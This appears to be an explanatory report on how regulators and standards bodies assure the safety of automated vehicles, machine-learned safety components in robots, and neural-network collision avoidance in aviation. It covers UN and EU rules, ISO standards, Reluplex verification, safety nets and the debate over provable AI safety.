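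Regulation No. 185 did not bind anyone in 2026. In a notice of 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave the parties six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation takes effect at the end of January 2027 for every party that has not objected or chosen to wait. In *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, UN News predicted in June that the new rules would take effect in roughly a month, which was too early for Regulation No. 185.

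### What the manufacturer has to show

The January 2026 draft requires an automated driving system to be "free from unreasonable safety risks", as quoted by Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation. The system must also drive "at least to the level of a competent and careful human driver", a phrase quoted by the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers and their suppliers. The drafters changed some details before the vote, including parts of the fallback and data-recording provisions, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026).

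*A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, an article by the law firm Sidley, describes manufacturers' main duties under the regulation. The manufacturer needs a safety management system, a set of company procedures for finding and controlling risks from design to retirement. Internal and external auditors check it periodically. The manufacturer also defines the operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and lighting for which it designed the automated driving system. Its safety case must show that the driving system is safe within that domain.

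The evidence comes from simulation, test tracks and public roads. The manufacturer must show that its simulation tools are credible, and some of the draft's requirements cover the qualifications of the staff involved. Authorities can audit the evidence or order further tests. Draft guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026) would let authorities choose test scenarios inside, at the edge of or outside the operational design domain.

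The rules cover ordinary driving, critical situations and failures. In ordinary driving, the system must obey traffic law, respond to emergency vehicles and avoid disrupting traffic unreasonably. It also "shall not cause collisions", which resembles the promise of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, but that model defines the cause of a crash mathematically, while the UN rules leave it to investigation. Proposed guidance would require the manufacturer to analyse the root cause of any collision during approval testing and, if its system had contributed, to show how it had fixed the problem.

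If the car can't avoid a collision, it must try to make the collision less severe. Afterwards it must stay where it is unless a road safety agent, such as a police officer, directs it to move. This provision would have prohibited the Cruise car in San Francisco from pulling over after its collision. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation objects that the provision seems to assume help is always close by.

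### Fallback and reporting

When the system fails or the car leaves its operational design domain, the car may have to fall back to a safe state, which the UN texts call a "mitigated risk condition" and most of the industry calls a "minimal risk condition".

The UN rules specify when a car must reach this condition but not how. According to a guidance draft summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, the car should end up stationary with its parking brake on. It might stop in its lane or on the shoulder, leave the motorway, or drive to the nearest parking space.

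The car must aim to stop in a safe location, according to *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) from the engineering society SAE International, but the regulation does not define an unsafe one. SAE's *ADS* (2026) points out that manufacturers need not report that a car stopped in an unsafe place or came into conflict with other road users while getting there. The Cruise car's second movement was such a conflict. A manufacturer would have had to report that crash anyway because of the injury, but a similar manoeuvre that hurt nobody might go unreported.

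Manufacturers must promptly notify the authorities of the most serious events, called critical occurrences. They must also send short-term reports on critical and significant events and periodic reports on wider trends. The draft's criteria include an injury that needs medical attention and damage that requires a tow truck. A data recorder in the vehicle must store safety-relevant information for investigators.

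The drafters left remote assistance for a later version, although Cruise's remote staff were involved in the San Francisco incident. They plan at least two rounds of amendments, with final drafts due by January 2029, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

### No required proof, monitor or failure rate

Sidley notes that the global regulation neither sets quantitative performance requirements nor mandates any specific technology. A manufacturer therefore need not supply a formal proof, install a runtime monitor or demonstrate a failure rate per hour, but it may use any of these as evidence. For example, it could include in its safety case a machine-checked proof of its braking rule, based on IEEE 2846's assumptions about other road users, or compare its vehicles' crash rate with that of human drivers.

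The manufacturer also decides how to define the competent and careful driver. It can compare its system with a model of a driver or with data on real drivers, or it can define good driving behaviour and test for that. The draft guidance does not favour any of these approaches, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

An earlier UN rule relied much more on numbers. UN Regulation No. 157, which WP.29 adopted in 2020, covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways and similar roads. The original version allowed speeds up to 60 km/h, and a later amendment raised this to 130 km/h. When a slower vehicle cuts in, the car must avoid a collision if the time to collision at that moment is greater than

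v_rel/(2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds

v_rel is the difference in speed in metres per second. The formula allows 0.35 seconds for the car to react and assumes it then brakes at 6 metres per second squared. If the car is travelling at 60 km/h and the other vehicle cuts in at 30 km/h, the limit is 1.04 seconds, or a gap of 8.7 metres. The car must avoid a crash at any larger gap. In another scenario, the car must avoid an unobstructed pedestrian crossing its path at up to 5 km/h.

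The guidance attached to Regulation No. 157 also models the competent and careful driver as taking 0.75 seconds to start braking after recognising a risk and braking at up to 0.774 g. A manufacturer could reuse this model in a safety case under the 2026 rules or choose another.

Passing the scenarios in Regulation No. 157 does not show that a vehicle can handle a junction or a school bus. The 2026 rules also apply to city streets, where nobody could list every situation in advance.

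### A worked example: a pedestrian who steps out

A safety case starts with a claim, breaks it into smaller claims and supports each with evidence. Suppose a manufacturer claims that its car will not strike a pedestrian who steps out into a street with a 30 km/h limit. If the car is travelling at the limit, needs 0.3 seconds to react and brakes at 5 metres per second squared on a wet road, it takes 9.4 metres to stop. The claim is false for someone who appears from behind a van 5 metres ahead.

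The manufacturer can narrow the claim to pedestrians who become visible at least 10 metres ahead. It can also make the car slow to 20 km/h beside parked vehicles, which shortens the stopping distance to 4.8 metres. The car would still hit someone who stepped out 3 metres ahead, with an impact speed of about 15 km/h. The manufacturer has to state this remaining risk in the safety case and argue that it is not unreasonable. According to one proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation*, some collisions with road users who appear suddenly are unavoidable.

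The narrower claim depends on four others:

| Smaller claim | Possible evidence | How it could be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The software detects the pedestrian in time | recordings from roads, track tests with dummies | the recordings contain too few unusual cases |
| The car starts to brake within 0.3 seconds | timing measurements, a proof of the braking rule | another program delays the command |
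| The brakes deliver 5 m/s² on a wet road | brake tests, analysis of component failures | the tyres are worn or the road is icy |
| The car slows down wherever its view is blocked | simulated streets with parked vehicles | the software does not recognise the blocked view |

Detection is the weakest part of the safety case. If the software detected the pedestrian in time in all of 3,000 independent recordings, the rule of three would give 95% confidence that its miss rate is below one in 1,000. A fleet that encountered 10,000 such pedestrians a year could still miss up to ten a year. The result also holds only for pedestrians like those in the recordings. Before the Tempe crash, an assessor could have exposed the gap in Uber's software by asking for evidence about pedestrians who cross outside crosswalks.

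A useful safety case also covers what happens when its assumptions fail. Guidance from the University of York on safety cases for autonomous systems includes separate activities for defining and validating a minimum-risk strategy outside the intended operating conditions, and for demonstrating that the system follows it. In this example, the manufacturer would need evidence that the car recognises ice and either slows down or stops driving.

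### Three standards that answer different questions

Manufacturers can organise much of this evidence with existing industry standards:

| Standard | Question | Example for the pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | What happens if an electronic part or its software fails? | The brake controller crashes |
| ISO 21448 | What happens if everything works as designed but the design is inadequate? | The camera software does not recognise a person in a costume |
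| UL 4600 | Does the safety case cover everything it should? | Nobody considered a person lying on the road |

For the most critical functions, ISO 26262 sets a target of less than one dangerous random hardware failure per 100 million hours. Like the failure rates for factory robots, this target covers only parts that break. The Tempe and San Francisco crashes fall mainly under ISO 21448, because the software largely did what its designers had intended.

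UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, lists topics and common mistakes that the writer of a safety case should address. It sets no minimum driving performance, so a manufacturer can follow it and still have an unsafe car, although an assessor should find it easier to see why the car is unsafe.

### Arguments for and against goal-based rules

The main argument for setting a goal instead of a test is that detailed rules go out of date. US regulators wrote many of the country's vehicle standards for the technology of the 1970s and 1980s (Federal Register, 2026). In March 2026, NHTSA had to propose exempting driverless cars without manual controls from rules about windscreen wipers and the display of the selected gear. The American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators also prefers performance-based requirements to prescriptive ones (AAMVA, 2026).

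A manufacturer can tune its software to pass a fixed list of scenarios. Under a safety case, the company must also look for dangers that regulators did not list, and update the case when the software changes. A 2022 European Union regulation already required documentation that a fully automated vehicle is free of unreasonable risk, alongside performance requirements and tests.

Consumer Reports and the Alliance for Automotive Innovation both object that the human-driver criterion cannot be measured. Two manufacturers could reach opposite conclusions about the same crash by choosing different but defensible benchmark drivers. At 50 km/h, a driver who reacts in one second and brakes at 7 metres per second squared stops in about 28 metres, and one who needs two seconds to react stops in about 42. If a car hits a pedestrian who stepped out 35 metres ahead, it has done worse than the quicker driver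 but no worse than the slower one.

Consumer Reports and the Alliance want different remedies. Consumer Reports warns that safety cases could become "unreviewed self-attestations" if regulators leave the judgment to the manufacturer, and calls for independent assessment. The Alliance wants objective tests where possible and otherwise more freedom in how companies meet the requirements. It argues that reviews of company processes depend on the reviewers' judgment, and doubts that outside testers have the technical capacity to assess these systems in complex traffic.

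The doubt about assessors is serious because the company chooses most of the evidence and knows its software far better than any authority. Confirmatory tests help only if the assessor can identify where the safety case is weakest. Under the 1958 Agreement, one authority's skill can also affect other countries. In January 2026, Switzerland asked whether the competence requirements for approval authorities would also apply to those that receive an approval from abroad. The United Kingdom's representative replied that they covered only the authorities that grant approvals, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

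More detailed guidance could narrow these gaps, and the forum plans to consider an official version of it in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026). But one revision of the draft removed references to statistical methods for choosing sample sizes in tests of the fallback response. The manufacturer would instead explain why it chose its scenarios and how many it used, so an assessor who thought ten successful stops were too few would have no agreed number to cite.

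For irreversible failures, regulators could keep the broad safety case and add a short list of "never" rules and numerical scenarios that every car must pass, because the combination would be stronger than either approach alone. The rule about staying still after a collision is already of this kind.

### The position of the United States

The United States helped draft the global technical regulation and voted for it, but the vote did not change American law. Sidley thinks the country "almost certainly will not" copy the text into its own regulations. US vehicle standards must be practicable and objective, so that a manufacturer can test its own vehicle and certify that it complies. The UN criterion does not meet these requirements.

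NHTSA announced on 10 March 2026 that it had started work on its own performance requirements for automated driving systems. It expects them to become one or more binding federal standards, according to its notice *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026), published on 31 July. In Congress, the proposed SELF DRIVE Act would expand the agency's authority over automated vehicles and replace varying state rules with a clearer federal framework.

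For now, an automated car that meets the existing standards can go on sale without federal approval of its driving software. A car that does not meet them, for example because it has no steering wheel, needs an exemption. In June 2025, NHTSA began attaching adjustable conditions to these exemptions, so that it can widen a vehicle's permitted operations as the system develops.

NHTSA otherwise relies mainly on powers it can use after deployment. Companies must report certain crashes, and they reported 517 alleged crashes involving automated driving systems between June and December 2025. The agency says its follow-up on crash reports, including those involving driver-assistance systems, contributed to seven formal investigations and prompted seven recalls by July 2026. Consumer Reports wants companies to report miles driven as well.

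## When a learned component may carry a safety function: EU machinery law and technical standards

The UN rules for automated cars let a manufacturer use learned software anywhere, provided that the safety case is sound. European machinery law is stricter when a machine relies on self-evolving, machine-learned software to protect people. From 20 January 2027, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the Machinery Regulation, requires an outside body to assess that software before sale. The regulation replaces a 2006 directive and covers factory and warehouse robots, but not cars or aircraft, which have their own laws.

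### Who has to check what

The regulation defines a safety component as a part that a company sells separately to fulfil a safety function, and whose failure would endanger people although the machine could run without it. The part can consist entirely of software. How the manufacturer must prove conformity depends on whether the product is on a list in Annex I:

| Product | Example | Who may assess it |
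|---|---|---|
| Not on the list | most robot arms | the manufacturer |
| Part B of the list | a scanner that detects people, a safety controller | the manufacturer, if harmonised standards cover all the requirements and it follows them; otherwise a notified body |
| Part A of the list | a self-evolving, machine-learned safety component, or a machine with such a system built in | always a notified body |

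A notified body is an independent assessor designated by a member state. Harmonised standards are European standards that give manufacturers who follow them a legal presumption of conformity. If the learned system is built into a robot, the notified body assesses only that system, and the manufacturer can assess the rest. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* lists six categories that require outside assessment, four of which are mechanical products such as vehicle lifts.

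When the European Commission revises the list, it must weigh the probability and severity of harm, including how reversible the harm is. A product type with a serious potential risk belongs in Part A if, for example, no harmonised standards cover it or existing risk assessment methods leave uncertainty. Both conditions apply to learned safety components.

The regulation also sets design requirements for machines whose behaviour evolves. The control system must not take the machine beyond its defined task and movement space. It must be able to record data on the decisions of its safety software, which the manufacturer keeps for a year, and someone must be able to correct the machine at all times. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings in ways that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning. For example, a packing robot could learn a quicker way to stack boxes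 but could not raise the speed limit on which its protective stop depends.

### Does a frozen network count?

The regulation does not define "self-evolving". On a narrow reading, the word covers only software that keeps changing after sale. The text gives this reading some support, because it mentions a machine's "learning phase" and requires manufacturers to assess hazards from the product's intended evolution.

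Intertek's *Self-evolving behaviour in machinery* (2025) argues for a broader reading, under which a network with fixed parameters may count as self-evolving if its training taught it to respond flexibly to new inputs. On this view, the evolution took place during training and shows in operation. Intertek is a testing company and would gain business if this reading were adopted. The reading also makes "self-evolving" almost redundant, since the same clause already requires the component to use machine learning. Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Control systems in the new regulation* treats machine learning and self-evolving behaviour as separate properties.

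A practical argument supports the broader reading. Freezing a network ensures that the robot runs the version the engineers tested, but it does not make the network's behaviour on untested inputs any easier to predict.

The answer may matter little for components that detect people, because they are in Part B anyway. The manufacturer could therefore self-assess a frozen detector only by applying harmonised standards that cover everything relevant. Standards for light curtains and laser scanners contain no method for showing that a neural network will recognise a crouching person.

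### How the 2026 omnibus changed the link to the AI Act

Under the original plan, a learned safety component in a robot would also have had to meet the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of EU amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026, moved machinery to a section of the Act's annex where only a few of the Act's provisions apply directly. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, a manufacturer will in principle not need a separate assessment under the AI Act.

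The Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028, when the high-risk rules start for AI in other regulated products. For about 18 months before that, notified bodies may have to judge learned safety components without detailed AI requirements. According to *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, in the meantime, compliance with harmonised standards written for the AI Act will count as conformity for high-risk AI in machines. But those standards are also late, which is one reason the EU gave for postponing the high-risk rules.

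The law therefore specifies who must assess a learned safety component but currently gives little detail on what evidence should convince the assessor.

### Classing a component by its role and by the available methods

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report that the standards bodies ISO and IEC published in January 2024, offers a way to approach that question. It classes a learned component along two lines. The usage level describes its role in safety:

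| Usage level | Role of the learned component | Example on a robot |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | makes decisions within a safety function | a network that detects people and triggers the stop |
| A2 | works inside the safety system but does not decide | a network that warns of a dirty scanner |
| B1, B2 | serves only as a tool during development | a program that helps write the stop's software |
| C | is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly | a planner whose movements make stops more frequent |
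| D | is outside and cannot affect it | a network that sorts the robot's maintenance records |

The technology class describes how well engineers can assure the component. In class I, existing functional safety standards are sufficient, so developers follow them as they would for ordinary software. In class II, those standards leave gaps that developers can fill with other methods, such as testing the training data, limiting the output or adding a conventional backup. In class III, no known set of methods is adequate, and the report offers no way to use the component in a safety function, although it can still serve in a role isolated from safety.

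A component's class depends on more than whether it is a neural network. A network with three inputs, for which engineers can check every combination, belongs much closer to class I than one that reads camera images.

TR 5469 is a technical report, so it contains no requirements to comply with. ISO and IEC have been drafting a successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, which was still unfinished in 2025. It has separate parts for requirements, guidance and worked examples. A technical specification can set requirements, but meeting them gives no presumption of conformity under EU law unless the EU adopts the specification as a harmonised standard.

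### Three designs for one robot

The robot arm in the worked example of a safe distance moves at 1 metre a second and must begin stopping when a person is about a metre away.

**A learned planner behind a certified stop.** The planner is at usage level C. The manufacturer has to show that the protective stop reaches the required performance level without the planner's help, and that the planner cannot disable, delay or reconfigure it. The speed and load limits on which the one-metre distance depends must also be safety functions, since the planner might otherwise exceed them. The manufacturer also has to estimate how often the planner's movements will make the stop necessary, because this affects the chance that someone needs the stop after it has failed unnoticed. If a failure goes unnoticed for an hour, that chance is about 12% when people need the stop once every eight hours on average,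 and someone almost certainly will need it when the rate is ten times an hour. Because the planner fulfils no safety function, it does not fall under Part A.

A learned detector that triggers the stop is at level A1, and in class II at best. It needs a notified body under the broad reading of "self-evolving", and probably under the narrow one too. The manufacturer has to show that the detector recognises people in all the positions, clothing and lighting that occur in the cell, that it responds within the assumed 0.1 seconds, and that the arm stops when the camera image is too poor to judge.

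Suppose people approach the arm ten times an hour. If the manufacturer applied performance level d's limit on dangerous hardware failures, one per million hours, to missed detections, the detector could miss at most one approach in ten million. By the rule of three, showing this takes 30 million independent recorded approaches without a miss, or 3 million hours of operation. A thousand robots working around the clock would need about four months, and retraining the network would invalidate much of the evidence.

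A cheaper design keeps a conventional scanner for the stop and lets the network slow the arm earlier, when a person is still several metres away. If the network misses someone, the arm stops abruptly instead of gently. The network then needs only level C, provided the scanner keeps its one-metre trigger. The trigger distance may shrink only when a safety-rated speed monitor, not the network, confirms that the arm has slowed.

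A single learned network, such as a vision-language-action model, can be responsible for both doing the task and avoiding injury to people. This use is at level A1, and a general-purpose model is in class III. The manufacturer would have to show that the network never produces a dangerous movement in any situation it might meet, and no known method can do that. Adding a filter such as AEGIS leaves the same problem with the filter's learned perception. The design could be defensible if the arm were too weak and too blunt to injure anyone, since it would then need no safety function.

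### The equivalent document for cars

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, addresses learned components in road vehicles. It draws on ISO 26262 to cover faults and on ISO 21448 to cover inadequate designs. Developers derive safety requirements for the learned component from those of the vehicle, specify and check the datasets, test the trained model, argue that the remaining errors are acceptable, and keep monitoring the component on the road. For a pedestrian detector, the dataset specification should call for people pushing bicycles, as the woman killed in Tempe was.

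The document sets no universal error rate. It is also provisional, since ISO has to review a publicly available specification within three years. A carmaker can use it to organise the evidence for a safety case, but whether that evidence is sufficient remains a matter of judgment.

### Aviation: compressing a table into networks

In aviation, engineers could specify the right answers for one learned component in advance. ACAS X is a family of collision-avoidance systems meant to succeed the one in today's airliners, and ACAS Xu is the version for uncrewed aircraft. Its designers modelled encounters between two aircraft as a Markov decision process and computed a score for each possible piece of advice, such as "turn left" or "clear of conflict", in every situation. The resulting tables are too large for aircraft computers. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) report in *On the Applicability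 of Safety Nets* that the horizontal table takes more than 2 gigabytes even after its designers thinned it by a factor of about 180, whereas a current flight computer has 512 megabytes of memory. Researchers therefore trained small neural networks to reproduce the tables.

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) built a program called Reluplex to verify such networks. Each neuron either passes on its input or outputs zero, so a network with 300 neurons has up to 2^300 combinations of active and inactive neurons. Within any one combination, the network is a linear formula. Reluplex searches for an input that violates a stated property and rules out large groups of combinations at once. One of the ten properties they tested was that the network never advises "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching. Reluplex proved most of the properties for the networks on which they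 were tested, but it also found counterexamples and sometimes ran out of time.

These proofs cover selected properties, so a network could satisfy all of them and still give different advice from the table in a situation that none of them covers. Christensen and colleagues also note that computing time grows exponentially with network size, and that in a later comparison no verification tool was both complete and able to handle large problems.

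### Catching every error with a safety net

With a safety net, engineers compare the network with the table in every listed situation and store the correct advice wherever the network is wrong. In flight, a check module first looks for the current situation among the stored errors and uses the network only if it finds no match. This gives correct advice in all of these situations even if the network is poor, but a poorer network needs a longer list of stored errors.

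Christensen and colleagues built safety nets for HCAS and VCAS, two simplified open-source systems for horizontal and vertical advice:

| | HCAS (horizontal) | VCAS (vertical) |
|---|---|---|
| Situations checked | 2.15 million | 36.5 million |
| Network agrees with the table | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Stored errors, approximately | 7,500 | 810,000 |
| Total size | 5 MB | 234 MB |

The combined systems gave the table's advice in every situation checked. The researchers trained and tested on the same data. This is sound here because the list of situations is complete, so the network never has to generalise to a new one, but it would be a serious mistake for a person-detector.

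The guarantee holds only at the grid points, and between them the software uses the nearest one. HCAS has 41 values for the direction to the intruder, and if they are evenly spaced, neighbouring values are 9 degrees apart. At the maximum range of 17 kilometres, the intruder could then be 1.3 kilometres to the side of where the software places it. For an earlier safety net, Damour and colleagues (2021) proved agreement over whole boxes of situations, but only for one moment in the encounter and fixed aircraft speeds.

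The savings in size are also smaller than they look. Christensen and colleagues compare their nets with the 4 gigabytes or more that the real system's table needs, but HCAS and VCAS are much smaller systems. Since the software rounds to a grid point and outputs only advice, a plain table with one byte per situation would do the same in about 2 megabytes for HCAS and 36 for VCAS, less than the corresponding safety net in each case, though more compact storage could shrink the VCAS net to an estimated 21 megabytes. A network is more likely to save space for the full ACAS Xu, for which the researchers estimate about 1.2 billion situations in each part of the table.

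"Correct" here means "identical to the table", so if the table rests on a wrong model of how intruders fly or how pilots respond, the safety net reproduces its bad advice exactly. Christensen and colleagues argue that the method meets several objectives in the European aviation regulator's draft guidance on machine learning, including those on verification against requirements, because the table is the requirement.

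A person-detector cannot use this method because no one could build a table of every possible image with the right answer for each. Even at 100 by 100 pixels and 256 shades of grey, there are about 10^24,000 possible images.

### Can anyone prove that a machine is safe in the physical world?

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending this kind of assurance to AI systems in general. Its framework combines a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, and the specification states which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification within the world model. The protective stop of a factory robot already fits this pattern. Its world model consists of a person's top walking speed and the arm's reaction and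 braking times, its specification requires the arm to stop before the person reaches it, and the distance formula supplies the proof.

The proposal is ambitious because it also covers powerful systems that act in open surroundings, where a few numbers are not enough. Dickson (2024) objects in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs apply to symbols, and that the physical world is too complicated to model accurately enough for strong guarantees to carry over. Nobody can measure the starting conditions precisely, and a model that fits today may be wrong after a part wears out. Experience with robots gives this objection some weight, since AEGIS had collisions despite its proof.

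Advocates reply that a world model can set bounds wide enough to include what happens without having to predict it. For example, the designers of the protective stop can bound how fast a worker will walk, even though they cannot predict where. The model can also express uncertainty as probabilities, so that the proof limits the chance of harm. A monitor can compare the model with the measurements and switch to a fallback when they disagree. Advocates expect AI to help write the models and proofs, since checking a proof is much easier than finding one. They can point out that testing also relies on an unproven assumption, that future situations will resemble the tested ones.

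These replies are convincing for movement over a few seconds, where physics limits how far anything can go. They are weaker over longer periods and for harms that don't depend on movement. Wide bounds can also leave a robot with no permitted action, and a monitor helps only if it detects the mismatch in time.

A middle position is to prove only a few limits on the learned system, such as on its speed, force, distance from people and region of movement, and to rely on tests for its behavior within those limits. The certified stop and any Simplex architecture with a verified fallback work this way. The designer has to model only the machine's braking and some limits on how people move, which engineers can measure and monitor.

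The disagreement is then about how many serious harms such an envelope can exclude. It can exclude most of them for a robot arm in a factory cell, but fewer for a household robot, which could produce chlorine gas by mixing bleach with an acidic cleaner while staying within every speed and distance limit. The designer could try to prove that the robot follows a rule about chemicals, which would depend on it recognising bottles correctly, or could keep it away from cleaning products. The Machinery Regulation prioritises the second approach, because it requires manufacturers to eliminate hazards by design where possible before relying on protective measures.
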